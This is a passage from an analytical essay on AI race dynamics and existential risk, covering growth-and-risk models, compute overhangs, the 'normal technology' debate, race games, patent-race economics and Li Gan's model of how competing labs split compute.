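This result holds only if the danger eventually ends. If technology stopped at a level with a 1% yearly risk, the chance of catastrophe would be 63% after a century and 95% after three. If progress continued but never made the yearly risk fall towards zero, catastrophe would eventually be certain, however fast the progress. The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* illustrates the problem with turning back using a hypothetical shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century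 again.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the danger may end because richer societies buy more safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. At first it may be worth accepting dangerous technologies for the sake of growth, but later it becomes worth giving up a lot of consumption to control them. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economists' idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. Faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In their main model, the chance of long-term survival is above zero only if each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the last. The same condition makes the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* so cautious.

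In their simulation, today's hazard rate is 0.1% a year and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years of fairly low risk. Speed would matter more if the hazard rate were much higher, like the 1% in the worked case.

The simulation speeds up all technology that affects the risk, but an AI race mostly speeds up AI. Vaccines, laws and people's understanding of the new systems may not keep up. The authors also say their result isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies, because in their model faster growth reduces risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that if Andreessen thinks society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety, their paper doesn't support that view.

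### What makes slower progress safer

Transition risk can reverse the result. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% at the current speed and changes with speed. If it grows in proportion to speed, going half as fast halves the yearly risk but doubles the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Only stopping progress altogether would change it. If the yearly risk grows with the square of speed, going half as fast cuts it to a quarter, and the total risk falls.

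| Yearly risk | Half speed (20 years) | Current speed (10 years) | Double speed (5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't depend on speed (state risk) | 18.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Grows in proportion to speed | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Grows with the square of speed | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.1% |

Doubling the speed of AI development could easily more than double the risk. A developer that releases two new models in quick succession may not have time to learn from the first one's mistakes before training the second, and its safety staff have to divide their attention. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that good policy can sometimes make faster progress safer even then, because faster change makes people take more precautions. This works best when one precaution covers many dangers. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases helps against every risky biology experiment under way, whereas each laboratory needs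 its own safety equipment. Testing AI models seems to fall in between, since researchers can reuse their methods but have to examine each new model.

If both kinds of risk exist, the safest speed is between stopping and going as fast as possible. Suppose the state risk is *s* a year, and the transition risk is *c* a year at the current speed and grows with the square of speed. The safest speed is then √(*s*/*c*) times the current one. The current speed is therefore safest if both risks are 1%, and half that speed is safest if the state risk is a quarter of the transition risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the paper's general point that the safest growth rate may be finite but is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

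*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the state risks that faster AI would remove are small. If the only other dangers were natural ones, such as asteroids, delaying superintelligence by a year would add about 0.0001% to the natural risk while lowering the risk from AI by about 1%. Nuclear war adds more risk, but the paper estimates the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at only about 1 in 1,000 per century. On these numbers, rushing to build superintelligence to escape other dangers would increase the total risk.

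Existing AI systems may be a larger source of state risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose how fast to improve their AI while safety advances at a fixed rate. If the companies get ahead of safety and then pause, the danger from what they have already built continues until safety catches up. Suppose they are ahead by one year of progress at full speed, and safety advances half as fast. A pause would then have to last two years, but if they continued at full speed, the gap would keep growing. Pausing is a way out of the danger in this model because safety improves with time.

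The same assumption can reverse the result of the worked case. Suppose the dangerous period starts in 10 years at the current speed and in 20 years at half speed, and that safety researchers use the extra decade to cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.3%. Over its 20 dangerous years, the slower path then has a total risk of about 5.8%, compared with 9.5% on the faster path. The slower path is safer whenever the extra time cuts the yearly risk by more than half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example, in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable and speeding up everything else lowers the chance of survival to zero.

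Safety knowledge probably depends partly on time and partly on having the right models to study. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 and Bostrom's hopes for the period just after AGI both assume that researchers need those models. If they are right, an early slowdown mostly prolongs exposure to whatever state risk there is, while a later one gives researchers time when they can use it best.

### Held-back progress and larger jumps

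Slowing down now might also make AI advance more suddenly later. During a pause on training more capable models, companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep finding better training methods. When the pause ended, a developer could use all of this at once. Bostrom lists this compute-overhang argument among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. He adds that society would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. In an extreme case, the pause might last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary home computers, where nobody could regulate them.

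If available compute and the efficiency of training each doubled every year, a two-year pause would let the next model use the equivalent of 16 times as much compute as the last one. Without the pause, developers would reach the same point in two or more smaller steps, such as two fourfold increases, and could learn from each step before taking the next.

Such a jump is worst in the case where slower progress is safest. Suppose again that transition risk grows with the square of speed and is 1% a year at the current speed. Two years at that speed add about 2% of risk. A year of no progress followed by a year at double speed produces the same total progress but adds about 4%. People worried about transition risk should therefore want progress to be steady as well as slow.

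Whether an overhang builds up depends on what the pause covers. Limits on making or buying chips would reduce the overhang. Companies might also buy fewer chips anyway if they couldn't train larger models, though they would still want chips to run the models they already had. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on compute for capabilities work would leave plenty of chips available. If the cap ended overnight, companies could in principle put nearly seven times as much compute into capabilities work. Raising the cap in stages would avoid most of that jump.

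## The case that there is no runaway race

Amodei, Bostrom and many of their critics expect AI to advance very quickly, and they think no developer can easily leave the race. Some sceptics reply that even very capable models will change the world slowly, so no runaway is imminent. Others say that the race is a choice, or partly a story, and that the usual reasons for joining it are reasons to stay out. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other.

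### Better models, slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI and that it will take decades to transform the economy, not that it is unimportant.

One argument against a runaway race is that a better model directly speeds up only the start of a longer process. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor that writes programs. People then have to adopt the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt to it. Even if AI found a promising drug in a week, the clinical trials could still take years, which would make it harder to cure most major diseases within a decade, as Amodei hopes.

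Even making a reliable product takes time, because some failures show up only in real use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan discusses this with Ajeya Cotra, who worries much more than he does about sudden change. A travel-booking agent has to learn from real bookings that go wrong, and few travellers want to risk a failed booking. Mistakes also matter more in some jobs than others. An AI tool that writes research reports can be useful despite its errors, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong things wastes its user's money.

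In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave an example of slow adoption in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. They also explained that recursive self-improvement barely featured in their essay because a model that improves its own design still faces outside obstacles, such as regulation or the need for real-world data. They admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement.

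### How the argument has held up in 2026

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Of the claims against a runaway race, this is the one that later evidence challenges most. By May 2026, Anthropic said Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. The evaluation group METR later estimated that Anthropic had made two years' progress in one, mostly thanks to AI. Salvaggio reports both figures in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) but is sceptical, partly because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

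In their conversation, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine looking inside AI companies and finding that they let models lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views. Anthropic's figure meets only part of that test, because writing most of a company's code is a narrower responsibility than the ones Cotra described.

Narayanan has since qualified his position. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might cause. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they have founded a research group whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. The qualified claim is easier to defend but less useful for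 judging whether the discontinuity is coming.

Their doubts about full automation have held up better. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data, and they stopped with more than half of one budget unspent. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results.

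Epoch AI got a similar result with a more measurable task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent something as good as a recent training method they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain. Both experiments came before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the limits they found may already be out of date.

If some of the research stays slow, it can limit how much the whole project speeds up. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work a hundred times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time, so it is only about five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which Narayanan and Kapoor use to explain why self-improvement might fizzle. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also thinks self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden take-off. A fivefold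 speed-up would still be enormous, and enough to cause the safety-testing problems that worry Amodei.

The evidence that AI is changing the economy slowly is mixed. The journalist Derek Thompson, in an essay that Kapoor and Narayanan discussed in May 2026, agreed with them about jobs because American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But Anthropic's large revenue suggests that businesses are adopting AI fast, even if buying it is easier than reorganising work around it.

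Slow adoption also offers little protection against the dangers in the alarmed case. Cotra worries that companies will use AI mainly to build better AI, so the rest of the world will see little change until very late. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, likewise suggests that AI research could speed up dramatically without most of the public noticing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that criminals don't have to wait for hospitals and banks to change how they work, and want society to prepare for misuse with better defences, such as screening orders for the materials needed to make a virus. The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI is like earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan seem to have a good answer to predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker one to fears about what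 could happen inside an AI company.

### The harm in calling it a race

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages cooperation and makes caution look like weakness. They said an actual race would also tempt competitors to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict, and that any winner might have too much power. ÓhÉigeartaigh has since called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2026 chapter that Rendall and colleagues cite.

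The spoiled-prize table suggests how talk of a race could lead to one. There, a developer should go slowly only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. A speech about the rival's determination to win makes the developer less sure. If the rival hears the speech, it also becomes less sure, and both may race although both would have preferred not to.

It is hard to tell how often this has happened, because people also talk about races when they are in one. OpenAI and Anthropic would be competing for customers whether or not anyone called it a race. The criticism is more convincing when applied to governments. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Yet Bauschard notes that the United States is estimated to have more than ten times as many data centres as China, which makes panic about falling behind seem odd.

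### Why race to your own destruction?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace objects to the idea that dangerous technology is inevitable. She points out that people eat very little sand, even without a treaty against it, because almost nobody would gain by eating it. If AI is likely to kill the people who build it, good information might be enough to stop them.

People also hold back valuable technologies. Grace's examples include nuclear energy, human cloning and vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines for decades, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have often adopted similar rules. China, for example, imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies, though no treaty required it to. But most of these technologies didn't offer one country power over the others.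 Nuclear weapons did, and they spread to several countries despite the danger.

Grace uses simple games to show when a race makes sense. In her arms race, building weapons costs 1, and if only one side builds them, it takes everything the other side has, which is worth 10, so both sides should build. In her "suicide race", building AI destroys everything on both sides, so neither side should build it. She then supposes that building has a 50% chance of destroying everything and otherwise works like the arms race. If the other side holds back, a side loses 1 on average by building and nothing by holding back too. If the other side builds, it loses 6 on average by building too and 10 by holding back, so each side should do whatever the other does.

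The same payoffs give a best choice for any chance of destruction:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other side does |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the other side does |
| Above 90% | Don't build, whatever the other side does |

Grace made up the numbers, and extinction is surely much worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, the 45% falls to about 8%, which is within the 5–10% chance of human extinction that Grace says the typical AI researcher gave in surveys. But the 90% doesn't change, because extinction is just as bad for a side that held back. A developer that is certain its rival will build should therefore build too, unless disaster is almost certain. So the game supports Grace when developers have some hope that others will hold back, but much less when they have none.

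Safety research might change this if rivals share it. In another of Grace's models, AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom if nobody works on making it safe, and the rival is racing as fast as it can. A developer that puts all its effort into safety gives up its 50% chance of winning. But the rival gets half the benefit of that work, and a safer win for the rival is better than an unsafe win for the developer. This result depends heavily on how much of the benefit reaches the rival, and a rival in a hurry might ignore safety research that slowed it down.

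Grace's later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), adds that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take on the people who most want the United States to race. They accept, for the sake of argument, what those people believe about superintelligence, and try to show that it makes racing a terrible idea. The argument goes roughly like this:

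1. The first state to build superintelligence will get a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
2. States understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.
3. A state that sees a rival getting close therefore has reason to attack the project or steal from it.
4. Such a large advantage requires a very sudden jump in capability, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of the system.
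5. If they keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country too, and democracy might not survive.
6. Each state would therefore rather that nobody built superintelligence than build it first.
7. States can check on each other, because a superintelligence project would need enormous, recognisable data centres.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium.

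Anyone who rejects the first premise can avoid the argument's conclusion, but loses the main military reason to race. The argument doesn't cover people with more modest reasons, such as wanting better drones or more customers. Katzke and Futerman say a country can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

The third premise is plausible but may exaggerate the danger of war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They think a country could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how close it was, or thought they could still win. If rivals thought they could still win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. But attacking a nuclear power also threatens the attacker's own survival. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs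 from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't attack the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union had stolen secrets from the Manhattan Project, so theft may be a likelier response than war.

The fifth premise gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter their leaders. Katzke and Futerman treat a state as a single actor that wants to survive. A president or party leader who expected to control the superintelligence might find the extra power attractive.

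The sixth premise would turn the race into what they call a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the spoiled-prize table. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then better for a state that thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

In another of their examples, which favors racing, the United States is about to build superintelligence, with a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, which the United States considers just as bad. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. If war and the loss of democracy raised the total danger of building to 50%, it would still have to be more than 50% sure. In the payoff table, holding back requires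 so little trust because being left behind is only slightly worse than racing, but Katzke and Futerman say that states see being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome.

States may therefore need good ways to check on each other, and events since 2024 have made the seventh premise harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But the companies now closest to superintelligence sell their best models to the public and train them in the same sort of data centres they use to serve customers. Katzke and Futerman also admit that checking would get harder if training became much cheaper or companies could spread it over many sites.

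The argument still creates a problem for supporters of a race, who can't claim that superintelligence would let America defeat any rival and also assume that rivals would do nothing, or that something so powerful would be easy to control. But it doesn't show that an agreement would be easy, unless building superintelligence is so dangerous that even a distrustful government would rather risk one.

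### Who gains from talk of racing and pacing

Some critics suspect that companies warn about the race because doing so is good for business. Karpf says all of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI would benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. One proposal would require every frontier developer to accept the kind of testing that Anthropic already does. This would add little work for Anthropic and more for its competitors.

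Karpf also doubts that Amodei's embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments require them to. Karpf thinks evaluators who earned far less than the Anthropic staff around them would eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers paid them as much as the staff, they would have the same conflict of interest as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed.

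None of this shows that Amodei is wrong about the danger, since a company can profit from people's fear of something that really is dangerous. Karpf himself thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. Grace, who had no frontier model to sell, argued in 2022 that people should seriously consider slowing AI down, and tentatively guessed that doing so was a good idea.

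A speaker's interests matter more when outsiders can't check the claim. Anyone can examine the argument that a race leaves less time for testing, but when Anthropic redacts the best evidence that AI is speeding up its research, outsiders have to rely partly on Anthropic's word and METR's judgement. The details of a policy also deserve more suspicion than the general case for having one. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival developers, responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which suggests that it doesn't help Anthropic alone, though it might help all three companies against smaller ones.

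## Does rivalry make AI progress faster?

Nobody can know how much rivalry speeds up AI, because that would require observing the same industry with fewer developers, or with developers who didn't fear each other. But since the 1970s economists have studied a similar problem, the patent race, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it gets most of the reward. Their models give some idea of what to expect from a few closely matched AI companies.

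### What another rival adds

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each pay upfront for a research programme. A firm that spends more has a better chance of success in any given month, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. When another firm joins, the others spend less because each is less likely to win, but the first discovery still comes sooner on average.

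Suppose each of three developers has a 2% chance per month of finding an important training method. Together they have about a 6% chance, so the average wait is about 17 months. If a fourth developer joins and all four cut back, so that each has a 1.8% chance, their combined chance is about 7% and the average wait falls to about 14 months.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption so that firms keep paying until somebody wins. More rivals make an early finish more likely, so a firm that raises its spending expects to pay the higher rate for less time. Each firm therefore spends more when a rival joins. AI developers have both upfront and ongoing costs, since they commit to data centres years ahead but pay for staff and electricity month by month. Under either assumption, an extra rival brings the first discovery forward.

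Both models assume that the newcomer brings its own resources and that its luck is independent of everyone else's. Neither assumption is quite true of AI. A fourth developer that hires its researchers from the other three and outbids them for chips lowers their chances as it raises its own. And if all four try the same idea in the same month, they will mostly succeed or fail together. Sah and Stiglitz argue in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* that the number of firms needn't affect R&D at all.

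### Close races and lopsided ones

In Loury's model, a firm that has done research for five years has no better chance of success this month than a newcomer that spends the same. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected that this isn't really a race, because nobody can pull ahead. Their model lets firms build up experience, and assumes that two firms would lose money if both kept going from the start.

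If the follower can never overtake, it gives up at once, even if the leader has only a tiny head start. Both firms know that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. The follower would have to quit then, so it has no reason to start. If the follower can overtake, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a firm drops out only when it falls far behind. The follower can overtake either by reaching the next stage of research first or by catching up in secret before the leader can respond.

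Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that both firms speed up if the follower catches up.

The frontier developers are in a close race and often overtake one another. Google went from seventh place to third in eleven weeks this autumn, and every leading company keeps its newest models private for a while. If these theories are right, the developers are working harder than they would if one of them had a two-year lead.

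Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on how a competitor's position in a race affects investment. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people and had them choose how much to invest in each round of a race. Tied players invested most, leaders came next and followers invested least. But an earlier experiment by Zizzo, also published as *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were only slightly behind, and that a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly.

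AI developers that fall behind don't always give up. In 2025, after a poor reception for its Llama 4 models, Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and offered rivals' researchers enormous salaries. This looks like the simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski that Gilbert (2006) describes in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, in which a leader can ease off because of what it already knows while the follower works harder to catch up. Meta could afford this because of its advertising revenue, and a start-up that fell as far behind might well have dropped out.

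### Competition and innovation in other industries

The best-known evidence on whether competition makes firms more inventive comes from Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*. They studied 311 firms listed in London from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting each firm's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how small profits were relative to sales. As competition increased, innovation rose until profits were about 5% of sales, then fell. The pattern held when they used privatisations, European trade reforms and monopoly investigations to isolate changes in competition that innovation hadn't caused.

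They explain the curve by how much innovating raises a firm's profit. Suppose a firm earns 10 when it is ahead and nothing when it is behind. If competition is gentle and two level firms earn 5 each, pulling ahead is worth 5 to a level firm and catching up is worth 5 to a laggard. If a price war cuts the level firms' profit to 1, pulling ahead is worth 9 but catching up is worth only 1. Fierce competition therefore encourages level firms to innovate and discourages laggards. Because one of the level firms then pulls ahead sooner, a very competitive industry spends most of its time with a laggard that has little reason to catch up.

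Aghion and colleagues also found more innovation, and a steeper curve, in industries whose firms were technologically close. That suggests competition should have a strong effect on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But their position on the curve is hard to determine, because it measures competition by profit margins, which are a poor guide for a company that deliberately spends more than it earns. The model also assumes that a follower automatically copies the leader's last advance, which implies that a leader one step ahead never innovates, but AI leaders obviously do.

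Later studies disagree about the shape of the relationship between competition and innovation. In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) list a negative relationship in American data and a positive one in Spanish data. They also cite evidence that innovation rose after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T, but that American cartels innovated more while they were operating than after prosecutors ended them. Griffith, who wrote the 2005 paper with Aghion, and Van Reenen think the upside-down U has held up reasonably well. They say the relationship is more often positive than negative. This is some reason to expect rivalry to speed up AI, but it gives little indication of how much.

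### How AI developers have reacted to each other

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a rival changing a developer's behaviour. Google had shown its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but let few people use it. A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", according to The New York Times. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, merged its two main AI laboratories in April and introduced Gemini in December.

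An old argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which Gilbert reviews, may explain why Google had waited. A monopolist that innovates partly replaces profits it already has, so it gains less than a newcomer would. Google made most of its money from advertising beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have reduced that revenue. Once OpenAI had a chatbot, Google could lose the revenue whether or not it released its own.

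It is less clear whether DeepSeek made OpenAI release models sooner. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned at length before answering. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had already said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would ship in a couple of weeks. R1 probably had more effect on what OpenAI released than on when. In August, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019.

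In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI declared its own code red. Altman told staff to postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health agents and focus on improving ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later. Training a large model takes longer than that, so the code red can't have done much more than bring the release forward. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The timing shows how closely the companies watch each other's launches, but both models must have been nearly finished already.

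Rivalry can make developers release models earlier without making them build models faster. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and releases each one three months later. If a rival's launch makes the developer cut that delay to one month, customers get the next model two months sooner, but new models still arrive every six months after that. The pace of research changes only if the early release helps the developer build the next model, for instance by bringing in money or showing where the current one fails.

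A company moving people and chips into research because of a rival would be better evidence of faster research. Google's merger of its laboratories and OpenAI's postponed projects both count, at least a little. Spending counts too. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta made capital investments of about $400 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to invest around $650 billion that year, mostly for AI. Fear of falling behind must explain some of this increase. But customers were also buying more AI than the companies could easily supply, and a monopolist would also have built data centres to meet that demand.

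Rivalry can also change which research gets done. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "existential race" for market share gives AI companies a reason to invest unevenly. A company may then make faster progress on whatever wins customers this year and slower progress on everything else.

### What rivalry wastes

Some of the extra effort achieves nothing. In Loury's model, each firm spends more than would be best for society because it ignores how its spending reduces its rivals' chances of winning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each spend money finding out which training methods fail, and mostly don't tell each other. Each also trains its own large model from scratch. A single company could use the same chips to try three different approaches, although it might also stick with one bad approach.

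Secrecy has grown along with the competition. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind almost every large language model since, and competitors used it freely. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, and cited "the competitive landscape" as one reason. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers for six months. When companies hide useful ideas, their rivals have to rediscover them, though the delay may be short because departing employees carry some of those ideas with them.

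Removing one developer might also make little difference because another would soon get the same result. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the time needed to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI released its work on 26 October. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. If either company had not existed, mathematicians would apparently still have had the result within days or weeks of when they did.

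*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) gives a theoretical reason why rivalry may not speed up progress. In its model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

But the near-tie shows only what would have happened if one company had disappeared shortly before the discovery. Both companies had spent years competing for the researchers, money and chips that made the discovery possible. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, Google might have kept LaMDA in the laboratory for longer, and investors might have given Anthropic much less. So rivalry may have made AI progress much faster since 2022, even if losing any one developer now would hardly slow it.

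### Gan's estimate: 18 months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI companies. He considers three equal, hypothetical labs during the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts. This period lasts 18 months if the labs race, but would last 69 months if one rule set the pace for all three. Gan takes the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

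Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for research into new capabilities. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the labs choose, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Models also become better at research as they improve. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a dangerous level of capability is less risky if labs reach it later, but spending longer at that level adds risk.

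Racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research. For any other share *x*, Gan's formula for the length of the period, *T* months, comes to

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50% / *x*).

If *x* is 50%, the right-hand side is 2.83 and *T* is 18. Halving the share to 25% raises the right-hand side to 3.59, but *T* rises only to 22.1. The delay is this small because halving research compute cuts the speed of research by less than a third, and because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

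| Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 50% (three labs racing) | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 66% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 0.06% (common rule) | 69 months | 6% |

To stretch 18 months to 69, the labs would have to cut their research share by a factor of more than 800, to about 0.06% of their compute. Research would nearly halt at first, but by the end each lab would have about 2,900 times its starting compute, and 0.06% of that is more than its entire original stock. The 69 months therefore depend on companies buying chips as fast as ever while using almost none of them for research. If the common rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

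So the main comparison is between a race and a near-halt. If rivalry only led companies to put half their compute into research instead of a quarter, it would save about four months.

According to the same formula, splitting compute among three labs slows progress. A single company with all three labs' chips would finish in about 12.5 months if it used half of them for research. It would be slower than the three racing labs only if it used less than about a sixth of its compute for research. A monopolist that felt safe might well use that little, or might never have raised the money for so many chips.

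### Why the labs in the model race

The labs in Gan's model go fast for three reasons. First, money that comes later is worth less, by 0.25% a month. Second, a lab that falls a month behind the others loses some of its chance of leading the market, which lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5%, for a total loss of 2.75%. Third, a lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the same delay by all three labs would cut the cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

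When all three labs slow down together, none falls behind and the total hazard falls. Under a shared rule, they would therefore accept any month of delay that cuts the hazard by more than 0.25%. Gan divides the 8.3% into 0.25% from the loss caused by waiting, 0.50% from each lab ignoring the hazard its speed adds for the others, and 7.5% from the contest over who leads the market.

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which of the two forces is removed first, because they multiply each other. If the prize first stopped depending on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction to the common rule's 6%. If each lab instead first took full account of the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average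 share across the two orders is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

In Gan's model, complete openness would also slow the labs to the same pace as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them towards the same danger. This result assumes that progress under openness depends on the labs' average research effort, so three labs that share everything go no faster than one working alone. In reality, sharing would save them from repeating each other's work, which is the usual argument for openness. Gan also notes that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals.

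Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. By the formula, they finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, roughly a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring. It falls mostly because the restrained lab has nearly stopped adding danger.

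Gan also has a version with only two labs, in which the period lasts almost 28 months. The difference arises because he makes each lab responsible for half of the total danger instead of a third, which gives each more reason to be careful. Whether losing a competitor delays AI by two months or ten therefore depends on an untested assumption about how to divide the danger between labs.

In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't change their reasons to race.

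### Where the model stops working

Gan's model can't be used to settle whether rivalry speeds up AI, because the speed of the race is one of its assumptions. Gan assumes that racing labs put 50% of their compute into research, then calculates that a year's lead must multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 to make them do so. Nobody has measured this effect. If the odds were only half as sensitive to a head start, racing labs would put 8% of their compute into research and take 29 months.

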